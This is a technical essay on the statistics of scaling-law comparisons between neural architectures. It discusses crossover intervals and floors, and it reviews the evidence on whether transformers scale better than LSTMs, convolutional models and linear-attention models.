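A published fit often gives an error bar for each parameter, but it isn't safe to combine these as if they were independent, because an error in the exponent usually goes with a compensating error in the coefficient. Even a single error bar can be misleading. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which refits the loss surface of Hoffmann and colleagues to 240 of their data points, estimates the coefficient B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Two standard errors below the estimate is a negative number, which would mean that more text makes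 the model worse. The paper therefore tests its estimates against the original ones using the full covariance matrix, which also records how the parameters vary together.

A bootstrap over runs automatically preserves these correlations between fitted parameters. For each resample, the researcher draws from P's runs and Q's runs with replacement, refits both curves, and calculates the multiplier and the crossover. If P and Q have matching runs, trained on the same text in the same order, it makes sense to draw them as pairs because they share some noise. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) uses 1,500 such resamples and plots the fitted parameters against one another. Some parameters are weakly correlated, while the one that controls the curvature is nearly independent of the rest.

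The resampling has to match how the runs were made. When there are several seeds at each scale, *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) uses a hierarchical bootstrap to get confidence intervals for the slope and for each point on the line. The intervals for individual points are more useful here because they show where the two curves are distinguishable.

Resampling also works less well with few runs. If each architecture has only five, a random resample leaves out the largest run about a third of the time, and the slope is then fitted over a shorter range. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) avoids this with a wild bootstrap, which keeps every run's horizontal position, randomly flips the sign of its deviation from the fitted curve, and refits. But five runs allow only 32 combinations of signs, and no form of resampling can make up for having so few runs.

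### When the interval has no end

The logarithm of the crossover is the difference in log coefficients divided by the difference in exponents. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a valid confidence interval for such a ratio is finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. Otherwise the ratio could be arbitrarily large, and the interval has no upper end. Franz warns that any method that always gives a finite interval, including the standard bootstrap and the usual linear approximation of errors, can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level.

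The classical solution, Fieller's method, amounts to testing at each compute budget whether the gap between the two log reducible losses differs significantly from zero. The confidence interval for the crossover consists of all budgets at which it does not.

Suppose that the runs for P and Q centre on c = 10, where the gap in log loss has a standard error of 0.003. Suppose also that the difference in exponents is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.002, and that the two errors are independent. The 95% interval for the crossover then runs from about c = 54 to c = 810. If the standard error of the difference in exponents is 0.006 instead, the difference is no longer significant. The interval then includes every budget above c = 31, and also budgets below about 5 × 10^12 FLOP, where the curves would have crossed if Q's were really the shallower one. The data still rule out a crossover at c = 5,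 but they can't show that Q will ever overtake P.

A researcher should keep the resamples in which the curves fail to cross or cross in the wrong direction, and report their share as part of the result. Discarding them leaves a finite interval that overstates the evidence for a crossover.

The formula gives a crossover whenever the exponents differ, even if the crossover has no practical meaning. With the coefficients and exponents that Gundlach and colleagues report for the LSTM and the transformer, it gives about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the smallest budget in their fit. A correct report would then say "no crossover within the data" and give the multiplier at each end of the measured range. The same applies to P and Q if the runs stop at c = 100. Q is behind by 0.05 at the smallest budget and by 0.002 at the largest, so its deficit shrinks but does not reverse within the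 measured range.

To show a crossover, the data must put one architecture clearly ahead at the low end and the other clearly ahead at the high end. Otherwise, noise can easily produce an apparent crossover. *DataDecide* (2025), which compares training datasets rather than architectures, found that rankings at a single small scale predicted the large-scale ranking well, which implies few real reversals. Yet its observed trends often crossed, and it notes that true crossovers are hard to distinguish from evaluation variance.

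Even a well-supported crossover is better reported as a range. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods of training models on images and text. It places the crossover between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP across three datasets, with training runs on both sides. That range reflects variation between datasets and is not a confidence interval.

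### Different floors and plateaus

The crossover formula requires a shared E. If each architecture has its own, we have to find the crossing numerically, and the curves can meet twice, once or never. At unlimited compute, the architecture with the lower E has the lower loss, whatever the exponents. If Q's E were only 0.02 higher than P's and nothing else changed, the crossover would move from c = 131 to about 2,700. If it were 0.02 lower, the crossover would be at about 14. If it were 0.06 higher, Q would never catch up. In a real fit, the other parameters would shift to compensate within the range of the data, but the extrapolated curves could still differ by this much.

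Researchers disagree about whether architectures should share E. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers that predict speech signals and found that a floor of 0.306 suited both, which they take as a hint that the floor is a property of the data. Gundlach and colleagues also found E close to 1.9 for all their architectures, and then fixed it at 1.9. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling studies in particle physics, argues that the floor also depends on the architecture, the input features and the optimizer. The loss of the best possible predictor is a lower limit, but training a given architecture may not reach it.

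The guide also shows how hard it is to measure a floor. It trains small networks to imitate a fixed network whose outputs contain a known amount of noise, so the true floor is exactly 0.01. A direct fit to the frontier recovers 0.0101, but only with runs that are very close to the floor. At smaller budgets the frontier is a straight line on logarithmic axes and doesn't show where it will bend. A fit of the whole surface in N and D gives 0.011, which is 10% too high. When two architectures are still far above their floors, a difference between their fitted values of E is therefore weak evidence that their true floors differ. Sharing E, as Chen and colleagues do with the value for their standard transformer, is the safer default, as long as the researcher repeats the calculation with several plausible values.

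If P's loss plateaus and Q's falls below that plateau, no amount of compute brings P to Q's loss, and the multiplier is undefined. The multiplier also becomes very large as Q's loss approaches the plateau from above, so a multiplier of 1,000 may only mean that P is close to its plateau.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, on the same small collections of text for many passes. With 100 million unique tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 and then began to overfit, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55. There is no compute multiplier at a loss of 3.55, because the next-token models never reached it and further training on that text made them worse. Earlier studies had found that, on fresh text, diffusion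 models needed up to 16 times as much compute to match next-token models.

The formula also fails when the curves have more than one power-law term, as those of Ferbach and colleagues do. The multiplier then does not follow a straight line, and the crossover has no closed form, but one can still solve for equal loss numerically and bootstrap as before.

### A crossover can be a line

If the fits are surfaces in N and D, two architectures have equal loss along a line in the plane of model size and text. Suppose that P and Q share E, α and β, but that Q has the smaller A and the larger B. Q then makes better use of its parameters and needs more text. Setting the surfaces equal gives

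D^β = N^α · (B_Q − B_P)/(A_P − A_Q)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope α/β, and Q is better on the side with more text per parameter. Each architecture's compute-optimal frontier is parallel to this line, so the two architectures rank the same at every budget when each uses its best allocation. A plot of loss against compute would therefore show no crossover, but the architecture with the higher loss on that plot could have the lower loss when both are trained on far more text per parameter.

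A single crossover budget makes sense only when each architecture uses its own best balance of N and D, or when both follow some other stated rule. *How to scale your HEP ML models* sets up the comparison this way, with only the total budget in common. It adds that the budget could be arithmetic operations, GPU-hours, energy or unique training data, and that the ranking of architectures might differ among these.

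When unique text is limited, the crossover also depends on the amount of it. Prabhudesai and colleagues calculated the loss gap between diffusion and next-token models for every combination of compute and unique tokens U, and traced where the gap is zero. The compute at which diffusion catches up grows as U^2.174, so doubling the unique text raises it about 4.5 times. They fitted this line to only three collections, of 25, 50 and 100 million tokens, and the third decimal of the exponent is not credible over so short a range. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the crossover comes later with more unique text, and earlier with larger models.

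## Do transformers scale better than LSTMs?

Transformers probably scale better, although the best evidence on text comes from very small models. Three studies trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, two on text and one on speech. In all three, the transformer improved relative to the LSTM as models grew, and the two that plotted loss against compute found a steeper curve for the transformer. The size of the difference in steepness is uncertain, partly because researchers have put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs.

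### Loss by position in the text

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, with the same 1,024-token context, and plotted loss against the number of parameters outside the embedding tables. The LSTMs had higher loss than the transformers, and the gap widened as the models grew.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also splits the loss by position in the context. Later tokens have more text before them, so a model that uses its context well should predict them better. LSTMs did as well as transformers on the early tokens, but their loss levelled off within about the first 100 tokens, while the transformer's loss kept falling through the whole context of more than a thousand tokens.

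This may explain why the gap between transformers and LSTMs widens with model size. For a transformer of fixed size, the loss on a token falls roughly as a power law in the token's position in the context, and Kaplan and colleagues found larger exponents for larger models. A larger transformer therefore gains more from each doubling of the context, whereas an LSTM whose loss has levelled off gains almost nothing.

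An earlier experiment on LSTMs alone is consistent with this. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) shuffled, replaced or removed earlier words in the input of a trained LSTM and measured how much worse its predictions became. On two standard datasets, the LSTM used about 200 tokens of context on average. It was very sensitive to word order in the most recent sentence, but beyond 50 tokens the order no longer mattered, so the model seems to have retained only rough information about the topic. The 200-token figure is compatible with the plateau at 100, because distant words can affect individual predictions without noticeably changing the average loss.

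The tie on early tokens is weaker evidence for the LSTM than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues also trained transformers on contexts of only 8 tokens. Even modestly sized ones beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts at the first few positions, because all their capacity could be used for predicting early tokens. An LSTM that makes little use of distant text may have the same advantage.

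The comparison also gives no exponent for loss against compute. The horizontal axis matters less here than it did for the Universal Transformer, since LSTMs and ordinary transformers both need about two operations per parameter to process a token. The length of training is a bigger problem. The default run in the study was 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total. If the LSTMs were trained for as long, a model with 100 million parameters saw about 1,300 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that Chinchilla used. The plot therefore compares the loss each architecture can reach with plenty of training, which may differ from the loss it can reach on a fixed compute budget.

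### Frontier slopes in speech

Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon, compared compute-optimal frontiers directly, but for speech. They used 23,000 hours of voice commands and converted each second of sound into 100 vectors that describe its spectrum. A network receives the vectors so far, reproduces the latest one and predicts the next nine. The loss is the total absolute error of these outputs rather than cross-entropy.

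The networks had the same input and output modules, with either an LSTM or a transformer between them. The LSTMs had one layer for every 256 units of width and the transformers had one for every 64, ratios chosen in preliminary tests.

Droppo and Elibol fitted both architectures with a shared irreducible loss of 0.306 and found slopes of −0.167 for the LSTM and −0.197 for the transformer. To halve its reducible loss, an LSTM would need 63.5 times as much compute and a transformer 33.7 times. The LSTMs did better at small sizes. Droppo and Elibol conclude that the transformer will "eventually be more efficient" if the trends continue, but they don't say at what compute budget.

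With these exponents, the transformer's lead would build up slowly. The compute multiplier grows by a factor of 1.42 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, so at 100 times the crossover budget, the LSTM would need about twice as much compute as the transformer.

The slopes are hard to trust because the losses were close to the floor. According to the formula that Droppo and Elibol fitted to fully trained transformers, the loss was about 0.336 for a model with 2 layers and 0.317 for one with 11. These losses are 0.030 and 0.011 above a floor of 0.306, a 2.7-fold fall. With a floor of 0.310, the fall would be 3.6-fold, and the exponent would be about a third larger. The formula for fully trained models uses a floor of 0.316, and Droppo and Elibol acknowledge that their estimate of this constant has limited precision. Because both architectures share the floor, a different value would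 change their slopes but may well leave the order the same.

The paper also describes a single learning-rate schedule for models of all sizes, which could have changed the slope of either curve. Speech may suit LSTMs better than text does, since predicting the next tenth of a second probably depends mostly on the most recent sound.

### Fitted curves for text

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on text. They trained on C4, a collection of web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens, and gave each model 40 tokens per parameter. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, including embeddings. With compute C in FLOP and an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fitted frontiers were

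LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

The multiplier here grows by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, which is faster than in speech. The table shows how much compute each architecture needs to reach the two losses at which the paper reports the gap.

| Loss (reducible part) | LSTM | Transformer | Ratio from rounded coefficients | Reported ratio |
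|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (3.4) | 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 4.4 (2.5) | 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP | 25 | 29 |

The recomputed ratios are about 15% lower than the reported ones, which rounding the exponents to three decimals can explain. A larger difference appears when Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training curves instead of the fits, which gives a gap of 5.9 at a loss of 5.3.

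Unlike in speech, the LSTM was never ahead in the measured range. The fitted curves cross only near 10^13 FLOP, far below that range, so the crossing isn't evidence that LSTMs are better for small models.

Gundlach and colleagues also fitted a curve to a transformer with older components, close to the original 2017 design. Its exponent was 0.089, so the change from the LSTM to this early transformer accounts for 0.022 of the 0.026 difference in exponents, and later refinements account for the rest. Hestness and colleagues had found no such difference between two recurrent networks, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network, whose exponents were both about 0.066. Those exponents, unlike Gundlach and colleagues', describe how loss falls with the amount of training data, so their closeness to the LSTM's 0.067 is probably a coincidence.

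### How fair is the LSTM's curve?

The reported 95% interval for the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001. It measures how well a straight line fits the frontier points, and Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the data to be larger sources of error. They refitted the curves with irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2 and found relatively little effect on the exponents.

The narrow range of compute is a more serious limitation. The largest LSTM run, with 20.5 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter, would use about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, so the 29-fold gap appears to depend on extending the curve about eightfold beyond that run. The fits also start at 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's slope is determined from only about one order of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues extend that slope by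 another five orders of magnitude in their estimate for 2023 budgets.

Each model has a table with one vector for each of 50,257 tokens, which it uses both to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. This table holds a large share of the models' parameters. In the largest LSTM, which is 384 units wide, it holds 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent layer holds the other 1.2 million. About 94% of this model's training compute therefore goes into scoring the vocabulary. In the largest transformer, the table holds about 13 million of the 29 million parameters.

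Counting this compute is legitimate, since both models must use it. But a study of larger models, where the table is a small part of the total, might find a different gap. A rough calculation that treats each frontier point as a run with 40 tokens per parameter suggests that leaving out the scoring step would cut the transformer's advantage by a factor of two to three. The LSTM would then need about 4 times as much compute as the transformer at the first loss and about 12 times as much at the second, so the transformer's advantage would still grow.

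**Context length.** Training adjusts an LSTM by tracing each error back through earlier steps. Gundlach and colleagues stop the trace after 32 tokens, a common shortcut called truncated backpropagation through time. The LSTM still carries its state forward beyond that point, but training doesn't directly improve its ability to retain information for longer. The transformer learns from connections across all 128 tokens.

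The short sequences also remove one of the transformer's advantages, because they end before the later positions where Kaplan and colleagues saw LSTMs fall behind. Their results suggest that the gap over 128 tokens should be fairly small. But the reported ratio implies that, with the budget that gets the transformer to a loss of 5.3, the LSTM's loss is about 0.5 higher. The truncation or something else in the recipe may be holding the LSTM back. Or LSTMs may learn more slowly from the same amount of text, which would not show up in models trained nearly to convergence.

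Gundlach and colleagues repeated the scaling experiment with a two-layer LSTM to check whether the main LSTM's curve was shallow because it has only one layer. The two-layer version did worse at every scale and had a smaller exponent. They note that earlier work generally favours one layer for small models.

That reply is good within the measured range but less convincing for an extrapolation, because the best depth may grow with the model. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width. By their rule, a model 384 units wide should have between one and two layers, and one 2,048 units wide should have eight.

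**Tuning.** Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM recipe from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), which carefully tuned LSTMs on much smaller datasets. That recipe includes dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Gundlach and colleagues omitted dropout because an LSTM 64 units wide had a loss of 6.5 with it and 5.9 without it, after they tuned the learning rate for both.

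To fit each architecture's learning-rate trend, they tried eight rates at each of 11 widths from 32 to 256 and found the best rate at each width by fitting a parabola. This is fairer than using one recipe for all architectures, but the trial runs used only 5% of the compute-optimal number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that short runs can tolerate higher learning rates than long ones, so the trend may give rates that are too high for the full runs. The four widest LSTMs are also wider than any in the trials, so their rates are extrapolated.

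Gundlach and colleagues note that their transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024 with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. This is a useful check on the transformer curve, but they found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so the LSTM curve has no comparable check. The gap between the curves depends equally on both.

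They acknowledge that extensive tuning at every scale could improve the LSTM's scaling, and that undiscovered "golden" settings could narrow the gap or even change the scaling relationship. They give the example of plain stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer. Researchers long thought it was much worse than Adam for transformers, but a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings. They lacked the resources for a similar search on large LSTMs, and they note that researchers took many years to learn how to scale transformers well.

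A 5% reduction in the LSTM's reducible loss would cut the compute it needs by more than half. Better settings would have to lower that loss by about 13% to close the 7.9-fold gap in compute, and by about 20% to close the 29-fold gap. These improvements, roughly 0.5 and 0.6 in loss, are much larger than the 0.024 range that Wang and colleagues got by varying learning rate and batch size on a billion-parameter hybrid. But dropout alone made a difference of 0.6 for a small LSTM, so a mistake of this size is possible for an architecture whose scaling has been studied so little.

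The gap would remain but stop growing if better settings lowered the LSTM's reducible loss by 8% at the larger scale and left it unchanged at the smaller scale. The evidence that the transformer is ahead is therefore stronger than the evidence that its lead grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the paper as good evidence that improvements which grow with scale are very important. The speech results also support this for LSTMs and transformers, since the transformer's curve is steeper there too. The two studies differ on how fast the advantage grows, and neither estimates that rate well.

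### An LSTM with a steeper curve

One experiment points the other way, although it uses a heavily modified LSTM. Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *The Languini Kitchen*, trained language models on 85 gigabytes of books and compared a transformer modelled on GPT-2 with a quasi-LSTM. An ordinary LSTM's gates depend on both the current token and the previous output, while the quasi-LSTM's depend only on the current input to the layer. The state update is then just a multiplication and an addition:

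c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + u_t

where c_t is the state at position t, f_t is the gate that controls how much of the old state to keep, and u_t is the new information. The update is linear in the state, so the quasi-LSTM is an early relative of the linear recurrent models, while xLSTM is a later and more elaborate redesign. The rest of the network is the same as in the transformer, with the LSTM cell in place of attention.

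Stanić and colleagues compared a transformer with a quasi-LSTM at five budgets, from 6 to 96 hours on one type of graphics card. The transformer made better predictions at all five. When they plotted the same results against arithmetic operations, the quasi-LSTM was ahead from about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, well within the transformer's range of 0.8 to 12 × 10^18. The quasi-LSTM needed fewer tokens to reach the same quality but used the hardware poorly. At the "small" size, with about 110 million parameters, it processed 11,143 tokens per second, while the transformer processed 55,416. An ordinary LSTM processed only 1,462, which was too slow for Stanić and colleagues to include one in the scaling experiments.

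The quasi-LSTM also improved faster as the hours increased, and they extrapolated that it would overtake the transformer at roughly 50,000 hours. This estimate is weak because 50,000 hours is about 500 times as long as the longest runs. The published line for the transformer also has no lower limit. It shows perplexity per byte, the exponential of the average loss per byte of text, which would be 1 for perfect prediction. On this line, perplexity falls by about 0.057 each time the hours double, so it would reach 1 after some 28 million hours, but real text cannot be predicted perfectly.

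The lead per operation is better supported, because it appears in the measured runs. But the transformers had a peak learning rate of 0.0006 at every size, and separate tuning might have improved them. The sequences were also only 512 tokens long, which limits how much attention can gain from distant text.

The quasi-LSTM's result suggests that the shallow curve may not be inherent to a fixed-size state. The quasi-LSTM also has a fixed-size state, but within a deep stack of transformer-style layers, which the one-layer LSTM lacks. The result does not refute the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, who chose a generic LSTM of the kind available in 2012 because they wanted to measure progress since then.

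## What happened when many architectures were trained across a range of sizes?

Some architectures that roughly matched the transformer at small sizes fell far behind it at larger ones, while a few kept a small lead almost throughout. The broadest evidence comes from Tay and colleagues, who trained twelve families of models at up to five sizes each. They concluded that the ordinary transformer scales best, but that conclusion depends on how they fitted the slopes and counted the compute. Later sweeps tested fewer families with more runs for each, and the results of several favoured hybrids.

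### Twelve families, one recipe

Tay and colleagues trained more than 100 models. They report sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, though the largest model in their results table has 29.6 billion. The table lists 54 models, and many of the unlisted ones are versions that differ only in depth or width.

Several families each alter one part of the transformer. The mixture of softmaxes averages several probability distributions to make a prediction, instead of computing only one. The GLU-Transformer adds learned gates to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, and the Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the network. The Performer approximates attention so that the computation grows linearly with the length of the text. Lightweight and dynamic convolutions replace attention with a weighted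 sum over neighbouring positions, and the MLP-Mixer uses ordinary feed-forward layers to combine information across positions.

All models used the same codebase, tokenizer, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Each was trained for 2^19 steps (about 524,000) on C4, then for another 100,000 steps (fine-tuning) on GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, which are collections of language-understanding and question-answering tasks.

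The models have two parts, an encoder that reads a text with passages missing and a decoder that fills them in. Tay and colleagues chose this design because some of the architectures can't easily predict text strictly from left to right. The loss is therefore the cross-entropy on the missing passages, so it can't be compared with the loss of ordinary next-token models.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
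|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| GLU-Transformer | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.58 | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.73 | 2.12 | 1.91 | 1.67 | – |
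| MLP-Mixer | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.46 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 1.82 | – |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |
| ALBERT | – | 2.36 | 2.28 | 2.20 | – |

### What the slopes measure

Tay and colleagues summarize each family by the slope of a "fitted linear line" but don't specify the axes. A straight line fitted to the transformer's five losses against the base-10 logarithm of the operations in a forward pass falls by 0.54 for every tenfold increase in operations. This matches the published slope, which is therefore probably the drop in loss per tenfold increase in operations and not a power-law exponent. The table below shows the published slopes for the other families next to those from the same calculation.

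| Architecture | Published slope for loss | Recomputed slope for loss | Published slope for task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| GLU-Transformer | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Funnel Transformer | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Evolved Transformer | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Lightweight convolution | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
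| MLP-Mixer | 0.32 | 0.46 | −0.03 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.12 |

The published and recomputed slopes for loss agree for the transformer and nearly agree for the GLU-Transformer, but the Performer's recomputed slope is about twice its published one. The published fits may include some of the runs with altered depth or width. The transformer no longer ranks first in the recomputed column, because the Universal and Funnel Transformers have steeper lines. Each line has only three to five points, so one run can change the order.

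A slope of this kind also penalizes architectures that are already good. If reducible loss follows a power law with exponent a, then at any point the total loss falls at a rate of about 2.3·a times the reducible loss per tenfold increase in compute. So if two architectures have the same exponent, the one with the lower loss has the smaller slope.

The mixture of softmaxes shows that comparing slopes can be misleading. Its loss is lower than the transformer's at every size, but its slope is smaller, which suggests that its advantage will disappear. Interpolating between the transformer's runs gives the compute that a transformer would need to match each mixture-of-softmaxes model. From Tiny to Large, the transformer would need roughly 1.2, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3 times as much compute, so there is no sign that the advantage shrinks. The XL model has a lower loss than any of the transformers, so this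 ratio can't be interpolated for it.

The compute figures for the largest models also look inconsistent. In an ordinary transformer, operations should grow at about the same rate as parameters, but from Large to XL the transformer's parameters grow almost fourfold and its operations by only 86%. At the four smaller sizes, the mixture of softmaxes needs at most 7% more operations than the transformer. At XL, the reported figures are 112 units for the mixture of softmaxes and 63.8 for the transformer, although both models have 2.9 billion parameters. If the transformer also needed 112 units, its recomputed slope would fall to 0.48, close to the 0.46 of the mixture of softmaxes.

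The Switch Transformer's low slope comes mostly from its XL model, which had a higher loss than the Large one. Tay and colleagues say they scaled this model poorly and advise readers not to take it as representative of the family. Without the XL model, the recomputed slope rises from 0.36 to 0.50. This is steeper than the transformer's slope of 0.42 over a similar range of compute, from Small to Large.

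### Comparing at equal compute

Models with the same size label can differ a lot in compute. The Tiny Switch Transformer has a loss 0.46 lower than the Tiny transformer's, but it uses 2.7 times as many operations. Interpolation suggests that a transformer with the same compute would have a loss of about 2.07, which would reduce the Switch Transformer's lead to 0.06. Matching compute also shrinks the Funnel Transformer's deficit at XL, from 0.12 to about 0.03, because it uses fewer operations than the transformer.

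The Evolved Transformer's reversal is also less clear because its small lead at Tiny came with 8% more compute, which would have slightly lowered an ordinary transformer's loss too. At equal compute, the Evolved Transformer is about level with the ordinary transformer at Tiny and Base and behind at the other sizes, by 0.06 or more at XL.

Using forward-pass operations on the horizontal axis doesn't cause this problem. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so total training compute is roughly a fixed multiple of the forward-pass count, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic axis.

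Training every model for the same number of steps does cause a different problem, because they all saw the same amount of text. The Tiny transformer had about 180 times as many tokens per parameter as the XL one, so the points don't lie on a compute-optimal frontier. In the loss surface E + A/N^α + B/D^β, fixing D makes the last term constant, so the curve levels off at E + B/D^β instead of E. An architecture that needs more text has a larger last term and levels off at a higher loss. It then appears to fail to scale, even if training on more text would lower its loss.

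Tay and colleagues defend fixing the amount of text as a way to keep a study of so many architectures manageable. They also expect the amount to matter less because they fine-tuned their models until convergence. This may be true of the task scores, but the loss slopes describe pre-training losses, which fine-tuning can't correct.

The evidence that the convolutional models fall behind the transformer as size increases is stronger than the evidence for the ranking by slope. The lightweight convolution's loss is only 0.03 above the transformer's at Tiny, with almost equal compute. At XL its loss is 0.26 higher and only matches that of the Base transformer, despite nearly seven times the compute. Dynamic convolutions have a loss 0.01 below the transformer's at Tiny and 0.21 above it at Large. The gaps at XL and Large are about ten times the variation between seeds that Kaplan and colleagues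 estimated, and unequal compute can't explain them.

From Base to Large, the Performer's loss fell by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. The Small, Base and Large Performer models needed about 3, 5 and 13 times as much compute as transformers with the same loss.

We can't tell how much of this is due to the architectures, because the shared recipe follows an earlier transformer study and the learning rate was not tuned separately for each family. Hestness and colleagues found that models which drifted off the power law often had poor settings, and a lightweight convolution that gains 0.01 from 88% more compute may be another such case. *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias*, a later essay by Tay, cites the study as showing that many changes to the transformer do not scale. Under the shared recipe, the results for the convolutions and the Performer support that claim, but those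 for the mixture of softmaxes do not.

### Loss and task scores

The losses also don't reliably predict how well different architectures do after fine-tuning. The XL MLP-Mixer and the Large transformer both have a loss of 1.61, but the MLP-Mixer scores 58.9 on SuperGLUE and the transformer scores 78.3. The Large Funnel Transformer has a lower loss than the Base transformer, but it scores 67.1 and the Base transformer scores 74.0.

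ALBERT gets worse on the tasks as it grows, even though its loss improves from 2.36 to 2.20. Its SQuAD score falls from 77.1 at Small to 64.3 at Base and 27.3 at Large. Tay and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their version shares parameters between the encoder and the decoder as well as between layers. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of sharing parameters between layers alone.

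They suggest that the convolutional models struggle because many SuperGLUE tasks put two pieces of text into one input, such as a passage and a question about it, and the encoder must relate them. This is hard for a convolution, which only combines neighbours. Filling in missing passages probably depends more on nearby words, so a convolutional model can do fairly well on the loss and still fail to relate the two texts.

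Across four architectures, changing depth or width gave similar trends in loss, but depth had a much larger effect on task scores. Comparing architectures by loss can therefore miss differences that matter to users, although fine-tuned encoder-decoders may differ from next-token models in this respect.

### Linear models at a longer context

The Performer's poor results did not settle whether linear attention in general scales poorly. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three later designs whose computation grows linearly with context length. HGRN2 is a linear recurrent model, while TNL and cosFormer2 use linear attention, which can also be written as a recurrence with a fixed-size state. Old information fades from the state at a fixed rate in TNL, at a rate that depends on the text in HGRN2, and not at all in cosFormer2. The baseline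 was LLaMA, a modern transformer design.

Shen and colleagues trained each architecture at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese, with a context of 8,192 tokens. They then fitted a power law with no irreducible loss term to the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the table, C is in units of about 10^20 FLOP, judging by the model sizes and token counts that the fits give as optimal.

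| Architecture | Fitted loss | Loss at C = 100 | Commonsense score at 7 billion | Retrieval score at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3.71·C^(−0.0798) | 2.57 | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| TNL | 3.54·C^(−0.0768) | 2.48 | 58.6 | 20.5 |
| HGRN2 | 3.48·C^(−0.0753) | 2.46 | 58.8 | 30.8 |
| cosFormer2 | 3.59·C^(−0.0756) | 2.53 | 57.9 | 23.6 |

The linear models had lower loss than LLaMA for the same compute, and Shen and colleagues conclude that they scale about as well as transformers. LLaMA's fitted curve is slightly steeper, but it crosses cosFormer2's only at roughly 15 times the compute of the largest run, and HGRN2's and TNL's at thousands of times that run's compute.

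Much of the linear models' lead comes from the extra operations that attention requires in LLaMA. At a context of 8,192 tokens, the smallest LLaMA needs about 3.2 times as many operations per step as the smallest TNL, while the largest needs only 1.3 times as many as the largest TNL. The ratio falls because parameter-related operations grow faster than attention operations as models get wider. At one unit of compute, LLaMA needs about 2.3 times as much compute as HGRN2 to reach the same loss, and at its recommended size it uses about 2.6 times as many operations per token, so the extra operations can explain the whole gap. At 100 units, LLaMA needs about 1.8 times as much compute but uses only about 1.4 times as many operations per token, so part of HGRN2's lead must have another cause.

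The same effect makes LLaMA's curve steeper. From the smallest model to the largest, the operations per step grow about 127-fold for LLaMA and 310-fold for TNL. If the two had identical losses at every size, LLaMA's loss would fall by the same amount over a shorter range of compute. LLaMA's exponent is only 4% larger than TNL's, and the shorter range could account for the whole difference.

Context length also helps explain why the Performer did so poorly in the earlier sweep. At the context length used there, the Large Performer needed only 4% fewer operations than the Large transformer, so its more efficient attention did little to offset any loss in quality.

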